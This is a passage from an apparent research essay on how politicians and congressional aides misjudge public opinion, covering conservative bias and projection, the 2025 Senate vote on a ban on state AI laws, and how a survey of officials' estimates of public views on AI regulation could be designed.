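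On repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, however, every Democratic aide underestimated public support and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. This pattern fits **projection**, the tendency to assume that others share one's own views, better than a general conservative bias. On all five issues in the survey, aides who supported a policy estimated public support 17 to 36 points higher than aides who opposed it. Long experience in Congress didn't make aides more accurate, and a close election generally didn't either.

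Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors in estimating public opinion, as did aides whose members received a larger share of their campaign money from the industries affected. But nearly all the business groups in the study were conservative and the mass-membership groups were liberal, so the data can't separate the effect of business from that of ideology. An office that already thinks its voters are conservative may also be more willing to listen to conservative groups.

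The researchers ran two experiments to look for a cause. In one, a list experiment, aides who saw four statements agreed with 2.84 of them on average, while aides who also saw a fifth, about gaining a new perspective on a policy from a campaign contributor, agreed with 3.30. The difference implies that about 45% of aides had gained such a perspective, but there were so few respondents that the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 98%. The fifth statement also concerned the aide's own view of a policy, which could change without affecting the aide's estimate of public opinion.

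In the second experiment, which is more relevant here, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and varied who had sent them. Aides were more likely to consider the letters representative of constituents' opinions when they came from employees of a large business than when they came from ordinary constituents. An AI company that organises letters from its staff might benefit from this tendency.

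### Politicians in other countries

The conservative bias also appears outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, drew on face-to-face interviews with 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Response rates ranged from 15% in Germany to 77% in Flanders. On average across the issues, 81% of the politicians analysed overestimated how conservative the public was, including those whose errors were small.

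On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. Right-wing politicians weren't consistently more biased than left-wing ones. Conservative citizens generally weren't more likely to have contacted a politician, except about pensions, so the explanation proposed for the United States doesn't fit these results well.

*Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?* (Walgrave, Sevenans and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 ministers, party leaders and parliamentary leaders with the other politicians in the same set of interviews, and found that both groups made errors of almost the same size when estimating public opinion. Politicians whom their colleagues named as good judges of public opinion were no more accurate than the rest. According to the University of Antwerp's *How accurate are politicians' estimations of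 public opinion?*, politicians were also no better than ordinary voters at estimating support for policies.

### Later challenges

Part of the bias may come from asking for a single number. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, ran an experiment with 788 Canadian municipal politicians in early 2024. Each politician placed the average constituent on a left-right scale and, in a separate task, drew how all the constituents were spread along it. The averages from the drawings were far closer to the truth and had half the conservative bias, though the vast majority of politicians still thought constituents were more conservative than they were. The result concerns general ideology, so drawing might not help as much with estimates of opinion on a specific policy.

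The drawings also gave evidence of projection, as politicians tended to start with constituents whose views were close to their own. Projection adds to the conservative bias among right-wing politicians and partly offsets it among left-wing ones.

Projection is also common among unelected elites. In the Niskanen Center's *When elites misperceive the public*, Alexander Furnas discusses research with Timothy LaPira in which officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimated how much the public agreed with them. *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, found that elites who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support by about ten points. Those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount, so two officials with strong opposing views could differ by about 20 points in their estimates.

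The conservative bias was still clear among Canadian municipal politicians in 2024. The evidence for American candidates and congressional aides dates from 2012 to 2016, before Donald Trump's first term changed who was protesting and writing to Congress, so it can't show whether the bias persists in those groups. The University of Antwerp's *POLPOP III* describes a new round of surveys, planned for 2025 in 15 countries, that also covers whether politicians notice which way opinion is moving. That would be especially useful for AI, because public opinion on it has changed within months.

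### The nearest evidence on AI

No published study appears to have measured how much officials, aides or executives think the public supports AI rules or worries about AI. Existing surveys of local officials, state legislators and congressional aides cover the respondents' own opinions.

The closest research compares what executives believe about their employees with what employees say themselves. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, reports that 76% of executives said their employees felt enthusiastic about adopting AI, while only 31% of employees without management duties said they felt that way. The institute concludes that leaders are "more than two times off the mark". But 76% is the share of executives who called their employees enthusiastic, not an estimate of how many employees were. The results would be the same if every executive had correctly guessed 31%,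 and 76% of them considered that enough to call their staff enthusiastic.

McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use* compares leaders' estimates with employees' own reports, though of behaviour instead of opinion. Senior executives estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) found that AI researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, which Communications of the ACM describes as the assumption that people distrust AI because they know little about it. A researcher who holds this belief about why the public is worried could still correctly estimate how many people are worried.

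### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the ban, states that passed AI laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues compare the vote with their national poll from that April, in which 58% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted strict government regulation of AI. They conclude that lawmakers, "whatever motivated" them, were aligned with the public.

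That is a fair conclusion about the direction of the vote, but the vote is very weak evidence that senators had read the public correctly. A senator who thought 51% of constituents opposed the ban would have voted the same way as one who thought 90% did. So would a senator who did not know what constituents thought but had heard from the state's governor. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ban, as did many state legislators and attorneys general. NOTUS describes the condemnation as so widespread that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice.

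Such a lopsided vote also can't show whether senators from states with stronger support for regulation were more likely to oppose the ban. It probably overstates how firmly senators opposed it, because a measure's remaining supporters gain little by voting for it once it is clearly going to fail.

The poll question doesn't match the vote closely either, because someone who wants strict regulation might want Congress to write it and the states to stay out. The House had passed the bill with the ban included a few weeks earlier, more likely because of its taxes and spending than because most representatives had misread the public. Both votes are therefore probably weak evidence of what members thought the public wanted.

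### What a study of AI would need

The cheapest version would ask officials about the national public instead of their own districts. Each official gives a number, so a small sample gives a more precise estimate than it would with yes-or-no questions. If 100 MPs' guesses had a standard deviation of 20 points, their average would have a margin of error of 1.96 × 20/√100, or 3.9 points, assuming a random sample. If the public poll had a margin of 3.5 points, the margin for the average perception error would be about 5 points. An error as large as the one on assault rifles would be easy to detect. At YouGov's prices, one such question would cost about £1,000, plus the cost of the public poll.

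District estimates would also show whether officials know how their own voters differ from others, and some of the data already exist. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports surveys on AI regulation in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that the surveys in two Arizona districts each covered about 500 adults and had a margin of error of around 7 points. That margin is too wide to judge a single representative's accuracy, but averaging across all 28 districts would reduce chance error to between one and two points.

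Finding enough officials would be harder. Two senior aides from each of the 28 offices would make 56 people, and at a response rate of 9.6% only about five would answer. State legislative candidates are a better choice, provided researchers contact them directly, as Broockman and Skovron did. Estimating opinion in their districts would require a much larger national survey that includes AI questions.

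Officials would have to predict answers to the same question the public was asked. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, found that 56% of those it surveyed in Representative Jay Obernolte's California district opposed efforts to "weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. A representative who correctly predicted opinion on a single national standard could still look badly wrong when compared with this figure.

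Surveys of officials also need to define "the public." Verasight, a polling firm, suggests that surveys of all adults may understate the pressure for AI regulation that politicians face from people who vote. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI oversight, covers 3,969 likely voters in eight states in *New Polling* (2026), so that poll would be a poor benchmark for an official's estimate of what all residents want.

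Undecided people can also make an official's estimate look wrong when it isn't. In Annenberg's poll, 52% of all Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, which was 78% of those with an opinion. Pilet and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding people without an opinion and telling politicians to leave them out of their estimates.

The questions should cover unpopular AI policies as well as popular ones. If every policy had 75% support, officials who guessed near 50% would seem to underestimate the demand for regulation. Researchers should also ask for officials' own views and their recent contacts with AI companies and campaign groups, to test whether projection or lobbying affects their estimates. A random half of the officials could draw the distribution of opinion instead of giving a number.

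Finally, the researchers could tell some officials the true figures and then ask all of them about a specific bill. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, those who received accurate information about the other party's voters became less supportive of undemocratic practices. A similar experiment on AI policy would show whether officials who underestimate public support for a rule would back it once they knew the true figure.
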